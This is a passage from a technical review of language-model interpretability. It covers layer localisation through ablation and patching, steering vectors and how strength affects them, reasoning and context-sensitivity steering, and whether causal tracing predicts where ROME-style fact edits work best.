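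Zhou and colleagues removed neurons from every layer of six mixture-of-experts models. The layers of these models contain several MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. After they removed the 10% of neurons in each layer that mattered most for code, the models solved at most 0.4% of the problems on two programming benchmarks. Removing those that mattered most for mathematics lowered GSM8K scores to about 1% or less. When they removed an equal number of unimportant neurons, scores stayed within five points of the original.

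These results show that a small part of every layer can be essential to a domain. They are weaker evidence that this part serves only that domain, because each set of neurons included some that other domains also use.

### Studies that compare depths

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) estimates how much each expert in a 32-layer mixture-of-experts model contributes to arithmetic, language and factual knowledge. The first layers were important for all three. From the seventh layer on, tasks in the same domain relied on similar experts, while tasks in different domains relied on different ones. These results fit the idea that domains share early layers, but they don't show that domains need different late layers, because two domains can rely on different experts in the same layer.

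Medical studies show that the layers a study identifies can easily depend on its method. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) patches the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a medical model of the same size. On two-choice questions about drugs, patching at the words that name a drug group had an effect in the first ten layers. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the same Llama model and a version trained further on medicine. On one of two tasks about medical jargon, the components that did best on their own were mostly in layers 17 to 31 in both versions.

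One study seems to place medical knowledge in the early layers, and the other in the late layers. Their different methods could explain this disagreement even if the knowledge involved is the same. Patching a word in the prompt works best in early layers, before attention has moved the word's information to other positions, while a component's direct contribution to the output tends to be clearest in late layers, where the answer is nearly complete. The evidence for the late components is also mixed, because removing them did about as little harm on the other jargon task as removing random ones.

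*Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by using the same test for chemistry and proteins. In the protein test, the base prompt identified a protein by a database code and the donor prompt identified it by name. Copying the residual stream at the last token from the donor run into the base run helped the model predict the protein's location. The patches that worked were in substantially later layers than in the chemistry test.

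This is some evidence that the relevant layers can vary with subject matter, but the chemistry and protein tests also differed in the kinds of name, the questions and the possible answers. The paper presents the protein result as evidence that the copied information is sufficient to improve the answer, not as a replication of the location found for chemistry.

### Stages that many tasks share

Layers might also differ by the stage of processing they carry out, whatever the domain. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One of their prompts has the form "Two months from March is". They tried to change the answer from May to June in two ways:

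- At the token "March", they added the average difference between the vectors for "April" and "March".
- At the last token, they added the average difference between the vectors on prompts that the model answered with "June" and on those it answered with "May".

Editing the input month worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and editing the last token worked in roughly the last third. The switch happened at almost the same depth for sums with days of the week and hours on a clock. By one measure, that depth varied by no more than 2.5% of the model's depth, which is less than one layer.

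Any transformer will show such a change at some depth, as is also true when patching one position at a time, so the informative result is that the depth hardly varied between tasks. However, the three tasks are closely related, since all involve counting around a cycle. Variengien and Winsor's patching experiments provide broader support because they covered much more varied tasks.

Haim and McNamee also changed the direction and length of the vectors separately. In the late layers, turning the last token's vector towards another answer changed the prediction, while changing only its length had almost no effect. One likely reason is that lengthening the final vector scales all the logits by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

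Models also process logic problems in stages. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts that state some facts ("A is True, B is False"), define an expression ("C = (not A or not B)") and end with a query ("C is"). They replaced the activations for one of these parts with an average, one layer at a time. Replacing the facts did the most harm in the early layers, the expression in the middle layers, and the query in the late layers.

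The late effect of the query is unsurprising, because the model reads its answer from the query's last token. The more informative result is that the facts mattered at earlier layers than the expression. This could have reflected the order of the text, so Chen and colleagues also put the expression first. The facts still mattered earlier than the expression, although their effect came one or two layers later than before.

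They also removed attention heads that seemed to look up the facts. In Qwen3-14B, removing 64 of these heads reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while removing 64 heads with no assigned role left it almost unchanged. The roles were less distinct in the other model families. Mistral was badly damaged even when random heads were removed, and Llama's accuracy stopped falling after the first eight heads were removed, whatever their role.

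These experiments used only problems for which a model answered both the original and an altered version correctly. Qwen3-8B got both right on 75% of the pairs when the facts came first, compared with only 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral. Guessing each answer independently would get both right on 25% of the pairs, so Llama and Mistral may have answered many of the problems used in their tests correctly by luck.

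Difficulty also changed which layers mattered. On harder problems, the tokens that state the facts still affected the answer in late layers. Two domains can therefore appear to depend on different layers just because one set of questions is harder.

### When the answer appears before the intermediate steps

The stages need not follow the logical order of a problem. To answer "What is the capital of the country where the author of *Hamlet* was born?", a person would identify Shakespeare, then England, then London. Some researchers have proposed that models take the same steps in the same order, each in a later group of layers than the one before.

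Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using questions with two to four steps. They copied a vector from the question into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe what the vector represents, to find the earliest layer at which a name becomes readable. The table gives the average of this layer for the first intermediate name, read at the question's subject, and for the final answer, read at the question's last token. Both averages are from unfiltered results.

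| Model | Steps | First intermediate name | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On four-step questions, Llama's final answer became readable at an earlier layer than the first intermediate name. GPT-J did not show this reversal in the same comparison. However, when Liu and colleagues read all the names at the last token of four-step questions, names from later steps appeared at earlier layers in both models.

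They suggest that the wording near the end of a question can activate likely answers in the model before it has worked through the steps. For example, a question that ends by asking for a continent has only a few possible answers.

The table shows when a name can be read, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that name. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues copied activations from a run with a corrupted subject into the normal run. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the right answer's probability more than corrupting them at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama, corrupting the early layers at the last tokens had much less effect than corrupting them at the subject. So although Llama shows the clearer reversal in the table, its early answer seems to matter less to its final answer.

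### A financial judgement with no single location

Some judgements may not depend on any one layer or direction. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, studied how a paragraph about a financial risk affects a model's advice to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. They inserted such a paragraph into documents based on the annual reports of 12 US companies and compared its effect with that of neutral paragraphs of equal length. In documents of 2,000 tokens, the risk paragraph raised the probability that Qwen3.5-9B-Base would say "sell" by 3.2 points. In documents of 128,000 tokens, it had no more effect than an irrelevant paragraph, although the model could still report its contents for all 12 companies.

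They looked for the activations that carry the paragraph's influence in three ways:

1. At the token where the model decides, they removed the part of the vector associated with risk in short documents and restored it in long ones. The effects were at most half a percentage point, no larger than those of the control edits.
2. At the risk paragraph itself, they removed the same kind of information from one layer. This did no more than removing random directions.
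3. They copied the difference that the paragraph makes at the decision token from short documents into long ones. This changed the result by at most 0.0002, compared with 0.0005 for a random direction.

All three results were null, meaning the edits had no detectable effect beyond that of the controls. A null result can occur just because the measurement is too crude. The model's normal 16-bit arithmetic rounded logits to steps of about 0.125, which would have hidden effects of the size Liu and Liu were looking for, so they recomputed the logits more precisely.

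An edit at a control layer produced a stronger statistical signal (t = 2.41) than the edit at the layer of interest (t = −1.38), but in the wrong direction. A researcher who tried many layers and reported only the largest effect might have wrongly concluded that the control layer was specialised for financial judgement.

Removing the features associated with risk from one layer made no detectable difference, even though recordings had shown them to be about 60 times as active in the risk paragraph as in neutral ones. That activity had made the risk paragraph look like a promising place to intervene. Later layers may have reconstructed the information, or it may have travelled by several routes.

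Further experiments support the idea of several routes. Some of this model's layers use ordinary attention, while others compress everything read so far into a fixed-size memory. When Liu and Liu replaced the memories in all the compressing layers with those from a neutral document, the risk paragraph lost about 65% of its influence. Putting memories of the risk paragraph into a run on a neutral document recreated about 44% of the paragraph's influence. Swapping memories between two neutral documents caused some disturbance but no consistent shift towards selling.

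Blocking every attention head's access to the paragraph removed 44% to 48% of its influence, after subtracting the effect of the same block on neutral text. Blocking only the heads that seemed to attend most to the paragraph had no clear effect. The judgement therefore depended on information spread over many layers of the model. Liu and Liu tested only financial judgements, so their results can't show whether these are more spread out across layers than arithmetic or social reasoning.

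## Steering reasoning by changing chosen layers

Zeroing or patching a layer tests whether an answer depends on that layer. To control answers to new questions, a researcher can compute a steering vector once from example prompts, then add it to the residual stream at that layer whenever the model runs. Unlike patching, this doesn't require a suitable donor run each time.

### Building the vector

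Suppose a researcher wants a model to work through sums in steps instead of answering at once. The most common recipe is called difference of means:

1. Write two sets of prompts, one that leads to worked solutions and one that leads to immediate answers.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the residual stream after a chosen layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average the vectors in each set and subtract one average from the other: $v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$.
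4. On a new prompt, add the result to the stream after the same layer: $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$.

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. If $\mu_+$ is (3, 1) and $\mu_-$ is (1, 1), then $v$ is (2, 0), and a strength of 0.5 changes a stream of (0, 4) to (1, 4). A negative strength steers the model in the opposite direction.

Averaging removes most of what is specific to individual prompts, such as the numbers in an arithmetic problem, but it keeps all systematic differences between the two sets, including unintended ones. For example, if the prompts for worked solutions are also longer, the vector will partly represent length.

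*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two widely used versions. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every position while the model generates text.

### Choosing a layer and a strength

The researcher next tries several layers and strengths. In a typical procedure, *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) starts with layers 16 and 20 and strengths from 1 to 5, and scores the answers to five questions for each of the ten combinations. It selects the combination that best expresses the desired trait while keeping an average coherence score of at least 75. It then tries strengths within 0.5 of the selected one, in steps of 0.1. Five questions are very few, so the chosen setting needs testing on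 new questions.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect for factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B.

A sweep should measure the target behaviour, the model's other abilities and its fluency, because one can improve while another gets worse. In one test in *Steerable by Design* (2026), doubling the steering strength raised a score for expressing the target concept from 0.50 to 0.82, but lowered a combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. Steering too strongly can also reduce the target behaviour itself. *PIVOT* (2026) steered a tutoring model towards particular teaching moves, which became more frequent up to a moderate strength and then less frequent.

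Milder steering can be fairly harmless on average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which steering at strengths of +1 and −1 lowered a model's MMLU score by only a couple of points. It also cites evidence that the same vector can strongly affect some prompts, have no effect on others, and shift others in the wrong direction, so an average gain can hide many failures.

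### What later layers do to the vector

A vector added after layer 10 normally stays in the residual stream, and it also changes what the later layers add. If the researcher adds the vector after layer $s$, the total change after a later layer $l$ is

$$\Delta h_l = \alpha v + \sum_{k=s+1}^{l} (\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k)$$

where $\Delta a_k$ and $\Delta m_k$ are the changes in the outputs of layer $k$'s attention and MLP parts. The sum depends on the prompt, and it can grow larger than the original vector. A vector added after the last layer has no such sum and can only alter the logits directly.

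Adding vectors at several layers compounds these effects. Suppose a researcher computes a difference of means after each of layers 10 to 14 and adds all five. Because the stream accumulates, the layer 14 vector already contains much of the layer 10 vector. If all five were the same vector $v$, adding each at strength 1 would put 5$v$ into the stream, not counting how the layers in between respond. *First-Order Steering* (2026) reports that steering at more layers did not uniformly improve control. *SYNC* (2026) similarly warns that adding several different vectors together can damage general language ability because the combined change is large.

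Steering too strongly damages all of the model's abilities because each part of a layer takes a normalised copy of the stream as input. When $\alpha$ is very large, $h + \alpha v$ points almost exactly along $v$, regardless of $h$. If the researcher adds the vector at every position, the next layer receives nearly the same input for "3 + 4 =" as for a question about France. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) suggests that even weaker steering may push activations outside their normal range.

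Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, mathematically analysed the effect of strength in a simplified model whose logits are a linear function of the steered vector. Each token's logit therefore changes linearly with the strength, but its probability doesn't. In an invented example, the logits of three possible first tokens start at 3, 2 and −1, and each unit of strength adds 0, 1 and 2 respectively.

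| Strength | "7" | "First" | "Step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 2 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| 4 | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 99% |

At a strength of 2, the model will probably begin a worked solution, and its wording can still vary. At 8 it almost always writes "Step", and because the vector acts at every position, it may keep writing "Step" indefinitely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in their model most tokens, like "First", become more probable up to some strength and then less probable. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at lower strengths than related ones, which leaves a range of useful strengths in between. They found support for these predictions in eleven language models. The strength at which a token peaks depends on the prompt, so no single strength is best for every question.

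### Changing the reasoning or changing the answer

A steered model may give a different answer because it reasons differently, or because the steering vector makes certain words more likely. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) introduces a test that separates these cases. Suppose an intervention is meant to change a running total from 7 to 9. If it succeeds, the model should answer 11 when the next step is "+ 2" and 18 when the next step is "× 2". A vector that only makes "11" more likely would fail on the multiplication step.

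Shih and colleagues used abstract moves instead of sums. They trained models to read a list of moves and write the state after each one, then edited the model's internal value for part of the current state without changing the written text. The next state the model wrote followed from the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the model's output changed to match.

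Shih and colleagues then examined a common kind of steering vector, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made a Qwen model convert verbs to the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. These vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the median change that the task normally produces at the steered layer, and they had little effect when scaled down to the natural size. Copying the natural activation at that layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of copying it at that layer and all later ones. The researchers chose these two settings because steering worked well there, so the ratios may not be typical. Still, the results show that a vector can produce the right answers without recreating the state in which the model normally gives them.

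### Control vectors for reasoning tasks

In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) tried to find a direction for good reasoning. Their positive examples were problems with correct solutions, and their negative examples were either problems the model got wrong or strings of 75 random characters. They took the main direction of difference between the two sets and added it at the middle layer of two Pythia models and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

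On the simplest task, the models had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to". The vector improved accuracy slightly. The researchers built it from sentences in which the correct name comes first, but it helped mostly on sentences in which the correct name comes second. They suggest that the vector encodes the name's position, in which case it would bias the models toward a position rather than help them reason.

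Mistral also improved on short deduction puzzles about which animals fear which. Højer and colleagues scored these by comparing the logits of a fixed list of possible answers, so the gain could come from a shift in which animals the model favored. The model became slightly less certain as it improved, though they had expected the opposite.

The results on GSM8K's word problems are more interesting because the model wrote out its solutions. One problem states that a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The unsteered model added 2 and ½ to get 2.5. The steered model wrote that half as much white is 1 bolt, then correctly answered 3. The vector changed a step of the written reasoning here, but any small disturbance can change a model's reasoning on some questions, for better or worse.

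This improvement occurred at a strength of −2.6. The negative sign need not mean that the model moved away from good reasoning, because principal component analysis, which Højer and colleagues used to find the direction, doesn't determine which end is positive. Accuracy rose and fell irregularly as the strength changed, and they measured it on the same test questions they used to judge success, so the best result may be partly due to luck. A vector from the animal puzzles raised GSM8K accuracy almost as much as one from GSM8K itself, which they take as a sign that the vector captures something common to reasoning tasks. That conclusion would not follow if random vectors of equal length helped as much.

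### A direction between reasoning and memory

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared questions that call for reasoning with questions that call for recall. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each question in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (pure reasoning). The vector was the average activation for questions rated above 0.5 minus the average for the rest. They added it for reasoning questions and subtracted it for recall questions, choosing the strength on separate validation data. The table gives the gains in percentage points for four base models.

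| Dataset | LLaMA3-8B | Gemma2-9B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning half | 9.3 | 15.5 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K | 4.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 6.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, memory half | 7.2 | 12.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| PopQA (facts) | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C-Eval (humanities, in Chinese) | 2.2 | 0 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

No score fell, but most of the large gains are on MMLU-Pro, the exam that supplied the rated questions. On GSM8K, the average gain is 1.9 points.

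The rating instructions make it doubtful that the direction represents reasoning itself. GPT-4o was instructed to add 0.5 if a question contains numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step. One example in the instructions was a legal question that should score only 0.35 because it belongs to the humanities, although it needs several steps of reasoning. The direction may therefore mainly separate calculation from other subjects. Hong and colleagues reply that it also separates reasoning from memory questions across formats, subjects and languages, but most of their reasoning datasets consist of maths problems.

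Hong and colleagues' best evidence comes from applying the same range of strengths to different tasks. As the strength fell below zero, accuracy rose on the memory half of MMLU-Pro but fell on GSM-Symbolic. General damage to the model would have lowered both scores. GSM-Symbolic contains 5,000 variations on GSM8K problems, with details such as the numbers changed. Accuracy fell less on GSM8K than on GSM-Symbolic, and a slightly negative strength improved it. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models had seen GSM8K's questions in training and partly remembered the answers.

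This pattern suggests that the vector changes how a model approaches a question, but the change could be as simple as writing out more or fewer calculations. The models had only 200 tokens for each answer, so a vector that affected only the length of answers could also change the scores.

Hong and colleagues also tested steering on 184 questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose activations lay on the "wrong" side of the direction for their type. Steering raised accuracy on them from 0 to 21%. This gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy that starts at zero can only rise, and MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, so random guessing would have raised it to about 10%.

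### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

Instead of computing a vector from contrasting prompts, a researcher can train one to earn rewards for correct answers. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, did this for mathematics while leaving all of the model's own weights unchanged. They trained a vector for one layer at a time and also a set of vectors for all layers together. These are average scores on six maths benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with layers numbered from 0 to 27:

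| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model, tokens chosen at random by probability | 14.3 |
| Original model, always the most probable token | 24.8 |
| Vector at layer 27, the last | 29.4 |
| Vector at layer 26 | 36.9 |
| Vector at layer 16, the best single layer | 40.1 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 |
| All weights retrained | 43.8 |

The vectors nearly matched full retraining. Sinii and colleagues sampled tokens at random when testing the steered models, so the fairest baseline is the original model's score with the same sampling, 14.3. But the original model gains 10.5 points by always choosing the most probable token, so part of each vector's gain may come from making the model's choices less random. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, vectors at all layers reached 25.8, while the original model scored 11.7 with random sampling and 21.5 when it always chose the most probable token.

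No layer follows the last-layer vector, so it can only raise or lower the logits of particular tokens. Its largest effect was to make the model begin its answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". Sinii and colleagues put "To" at the start of the unsteered model's answers, which raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the first word the vector promoted was "Step", and supplying it also helped, though the effects were smaller.

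The vector itself therefore mostly changes wording. The wording then affects the reasoning, because each word the model generates depends on the words before it, and an answer that begins with "To" is likely to continue as a worked solution. The vector makes the model more likely to use an ability it already has, and a researcher could get most of the benefit by typing "To" at the start of the answer.

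Besides making the same first word more likely, the vector at layer 26 favoured words for continuing the work, such as "calculations" where the model might have written "solution", and symbols that begin a Python comment. Most of its effect passed through the last layer's MLP and did not require changes in attention patterns.

The role of the middle-layer vectors is less clear. Sinii and colleagues tracked each vector's effect through the model to see whether vectors at different layers all produce the same change further on. The change that an early vector caused soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for later layers. By the end of the model, however, vectors from all layers except the last had similar average effects, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The last layer's effect had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others. The middle-layer vectors evidently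 act differently from the last-layer vector, but they could still be producing a broader preference for the vocabulary of worked solutions.

A vector's success at a layer also doesn't measure how much reasoning takes place there. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 scored about 21, far below those at neighbouring layers. Sinii and colleagues traced this to the way layer 25 normalises its input.

Vectors trained on one model often worked in related models, but how well they worked varied. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the instruction-following version 55% of the gain it got from its own vectors, while vectors trained on the maths version made it perform worse.

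### Moral rules and consequences

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, steered moral judgements. Each question described an action and asked whether it was acceptable, either "given the social rule that…" or "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Shi balanced the two judgements across the two framings so that a direction for framing would not just be a direction for "acceptable". Using a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Shi then found one direction that tracked the framing and another that tracked the judgement. The two directions were almost uncorrelated.

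Shi added the framing direction at layer 10 of 28, scaled to about 14% of the residual stream's length. This raised accuracy on 240 test questions from 61.3% to 65.0%. At a lower strength, the direction shifted the logits about 2.3 times as much as random vectors of the same length.

Shi added the layer-10 direction at each layer from 6 to 15 in turn, and each time it affected rule-framed questions differently from consequence-framed ones. These ten results are not independent, because a vector added at layer 6 is normally still in the residual stream at layer 10.

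Several results suggest that the vector shifts the model's preference towards one answer. Shi reports that it made "acceptable" more likely relative to "unacceptable" for all four combinations of framing and correct judgement. It produced a net gain of nine correct answers, eight of them on consequence-framed questions for which "acceptable" was correct. The model answered immediately, so it wrote no reasoning that the vector could have changed.

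Shi's main argument against this reading uses ten scenarios for which the two framings have opposite correct answers. Steering raised accuracy on the rule-framed versions from 4 to 7 out of 10 and changed none of the answers to the consequence-framed versions. Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" should have changed answers in both groups. But Shi notes that the model may already have been too confident about the consequence-framed versions for steering to change them, and three changed answers are little evidence either way.

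Removing the direction at layer 10 had almost no selective effect, so the model doesn't need it to make these judgements. On prompts with neither framing, the direction did not predict whether the model would reason from rules or from consequences. Shi therefore claims only that the model is sensitive to how a question is framed.

### Answering from the text or from memory

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model chooses between the information in its prompt and what it learned in training. For example, the model reads that the capital of France is London and is then asked for the capital of France. The correct answer is "London" if the model is told to use the text and "Paris" if it is told to ignore it. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow both instructions, then looked for the layers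 where the instruction takes effect.

To avoid testing every subset of the 32 layers, they used a search whose cost grows only in proportion to the number of layers. It patches the outputs of attention parts at the last token, from a run with one instruction into a run with the other:

1. Find a continuous range of layers whose patched outputs make the donor run's answer readable from the residual stream. The method reads the stream through a separate prompt, as Liu, Liu and colleagues did in *Layer-Order Inversion*.
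2. If later layers suppress that answer, patch those layers too, one after another, until the answer has a high probability at the end of the model.

Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer from London to Paris, and patching layers 13 to 15 was enough to switch it from Paris to London. These layers seem to carry the instruction rather than the answer, because when the answer was switched to London, London remained improbable until after layer 24. In separate searches, the layers that supplied answers from memory were 15 to 21 and 24, and those that supplied answers from the text were 15 to 25 and 30.

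Minder and colleagues then trained a direction $u$ of length 1 at layer 16, so that exchanging the stream's value along $u$ between two runs would exchange their answers. To steer, they deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value directly:

$$h \leftarrow h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

with $c = 6$ for the text and $c = -6$ for memory. Unlike adding $\alpha v$, this gives the same value along $u$ whatever it was before. The table shows how often each version of the model answered correctly in both modes.

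| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Written instruction | Value set at layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, trained on the task | 95% | 83% |
| Instruct, ten examples in the prompt | 92% | 83% |
| Instruct, no examples | 45% | 73% |
| Base, trained on the task | 83% | 20% |
| Base, ten examples in the prompt | 25% | 88% |
| Base, no examples | 0% | 0% |

Minder and colleagues found the direction in the version in the first row, and it worked in most of the others without adjustment. It failed mainly in the base model trained on the task, whose weights, they suggest, had moved furthest from those of the model where they found the direction. They used the same method to find a direction in Mistral and another in Gemma, although the Gemma direction achieved only 48% in the trained model, compared with 84% for written instructions.

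A preference for certain words can't explain this result, because the value is always 6 or −6 and so can't specify whether the answer is London, Paris or something else. Later layers must get the answer from the prompt or from what the model has learned. Like other trained directions, this one might still work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. However, the value along $u$ also differed between the two instructions in ordinary runs, and the versions with larger differences tended to do better at the task (correlation 0.91).

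The intervention changes whether the model answers from the text or from memory, and it works less well when the model also has to calculate. In the arithmetic problems, the prompt might state that 5 = 9 and ask for (5 + 1) / 2, which gives 5 according to the text and 3 according to memory. When steered, none of the three versions tested on these problems got more than 41% right in both modes. Minder and colleagues note that models generally did better when they only had to copy the final answer from the text.

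## Whether the causal layer is the best place to intervene

Nepal and colleagues found that removing layer 23 did the most harm to Qwen-2.5-7B's mathematics, but Sinii and colleagues' results suggest that this layer could be a poor choice for steering or retraining the model to improve its mathematics. In the closely related Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained at layer 23 worked much worse than one trained at layer 16.

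The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tests. Other researchers have tested the assumption directly by locating a behaviour in a model, intervening there, and checking whether intervening elsewhere works just as well.

### Editing facts where they seem to be stored

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT models recall facts, and then built an editing method, ROME, that changes a fact by altering one MLP. ROME treats the MLP's last matrix $W$ as a lookup table. When the input is a vector $k$ that represents a subject, the output is a vector $v$ that carries facts about it. To make a model claim that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden, ROME first searches for an output $v^*$ that makes "Sweden" as probable as possible. It then adds a small change $\Delta$ to the matrix so that, in the notation of Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge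 Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*,

$$(W + \Delta)k \approx v^*$$

ROME's default layer in GPT-J, layer 6 of 28, comes from tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing also predicts which layer to edit for a particular fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine different layers. For every fact and layer, they compared two numbers:

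- the tracing effect, meaning how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer in a run with a noisy subject
- the edit's success, meaning how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, the tracing effect at a layer and the success of edits there should rise together. At layer 6 their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to layers 4 to 9 could still change them.

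The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer probably came from failures at the last layer.

To give tracing more chances to help, Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all the combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in edit success, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results were most clearly related to edit success when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

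### Why an edit can work in many places

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add. In their words, "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They found this puzzling because later layers need suitable input from earlier ones.

The way ROME chooses $v^*$ offers a plausible answer. It runs the rest of the model during the search, so it can find a vector that leads to "Sweden" whatever the later layers add about Spain. Tracing only copies activations that the model produced by itself, so it shows where information is present in an ordinary run. An edit shows where a specially designed vector can determine the output.

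Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with truthfulness. They used probes to choose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated truthful from untruthful answers. Adding difference-of-means vectors at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and worked much better than adding them at 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This seemed strong evidence that the chosen heads were special.

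They then trained the edits to favour truthful answers instead of computing them from averages. With trained edits, random heads were often as good as the chosen ones, and nearly as good as fine-tuning across all the heads. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five each matched the full result, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

The chosen heads may have done better in the first comparison because of how the vectors were made. If a head's activations barely differ between truthful and untruthful answers, a vector made by subtracting one average from the other is mostly noise and works badly. Training can still find a useful vector for that head.

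### One layer for many facts

Hase and colleagues' main result is about differences between facts, so tracing could still identify a layer where intervening works well on average for a whole model.

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B. On each of five datasets, they compared editing all the facts at the single best layer with editing each fact at its own best layer. The single layer usually did almost as well. On one dataset, its success rate in GPT-2 XL was 98.7%, compared with 100% when the layer was chosen for each fact. The layers that worked well were largely the same across datasets, but they were in different parts of the three models.

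Tracing was a usable but imperfect way to find the best layers to edit. On a dataset of biographies, edits to the layer that tracing selected in GPT-2 XL had a success rate of 68.9%, compared with 82.6% for the best single layer. Datta and colleagues propose computing the gradients for the old and the new fact and picking the layer where the two gradients agree most. The layer this method picked reached 74.8%. Across several datasets and editing methods, the method improved the overall score in GPT-2 XL by only about 2% over tracing, which in turn beat random choice.

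Tracing a single prompt is much less reliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, gives an example in which tracing located "Paris" at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording.

Park and Jo studied language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing correctly indicated that the token to edit was the last one of the subject's name. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying edits.

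### Attention heads chosen by their causal effect

Localisation is more likely to help when steering with simple vectors. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that control a property of a whole response, such as whether it is in verse. No single token's logit measures such a property, so they compared complete responses.

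One original prompt is "Talk in prose. What is time?", and its contrasting prompt asks for verse. The model first answers both, which gives an original response $r_o$ and a contrasting response $r_c$. The researchers then run the original prompt $p$ again, with one head's activation $z$ replaced by its value $z_c$ from the contrasting run, and compute

$$\text{score} = \log P(r_c \mid p, z \leftarrow z_c) - \log P(r_o \mid p, z \leftarrow z_c)$$

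A head scores highly if its activation makes the verse answer more likely relative to the prose one. Longer responses have lower log-probabilities, but this shifts every head's score for that pair by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the heads rank.

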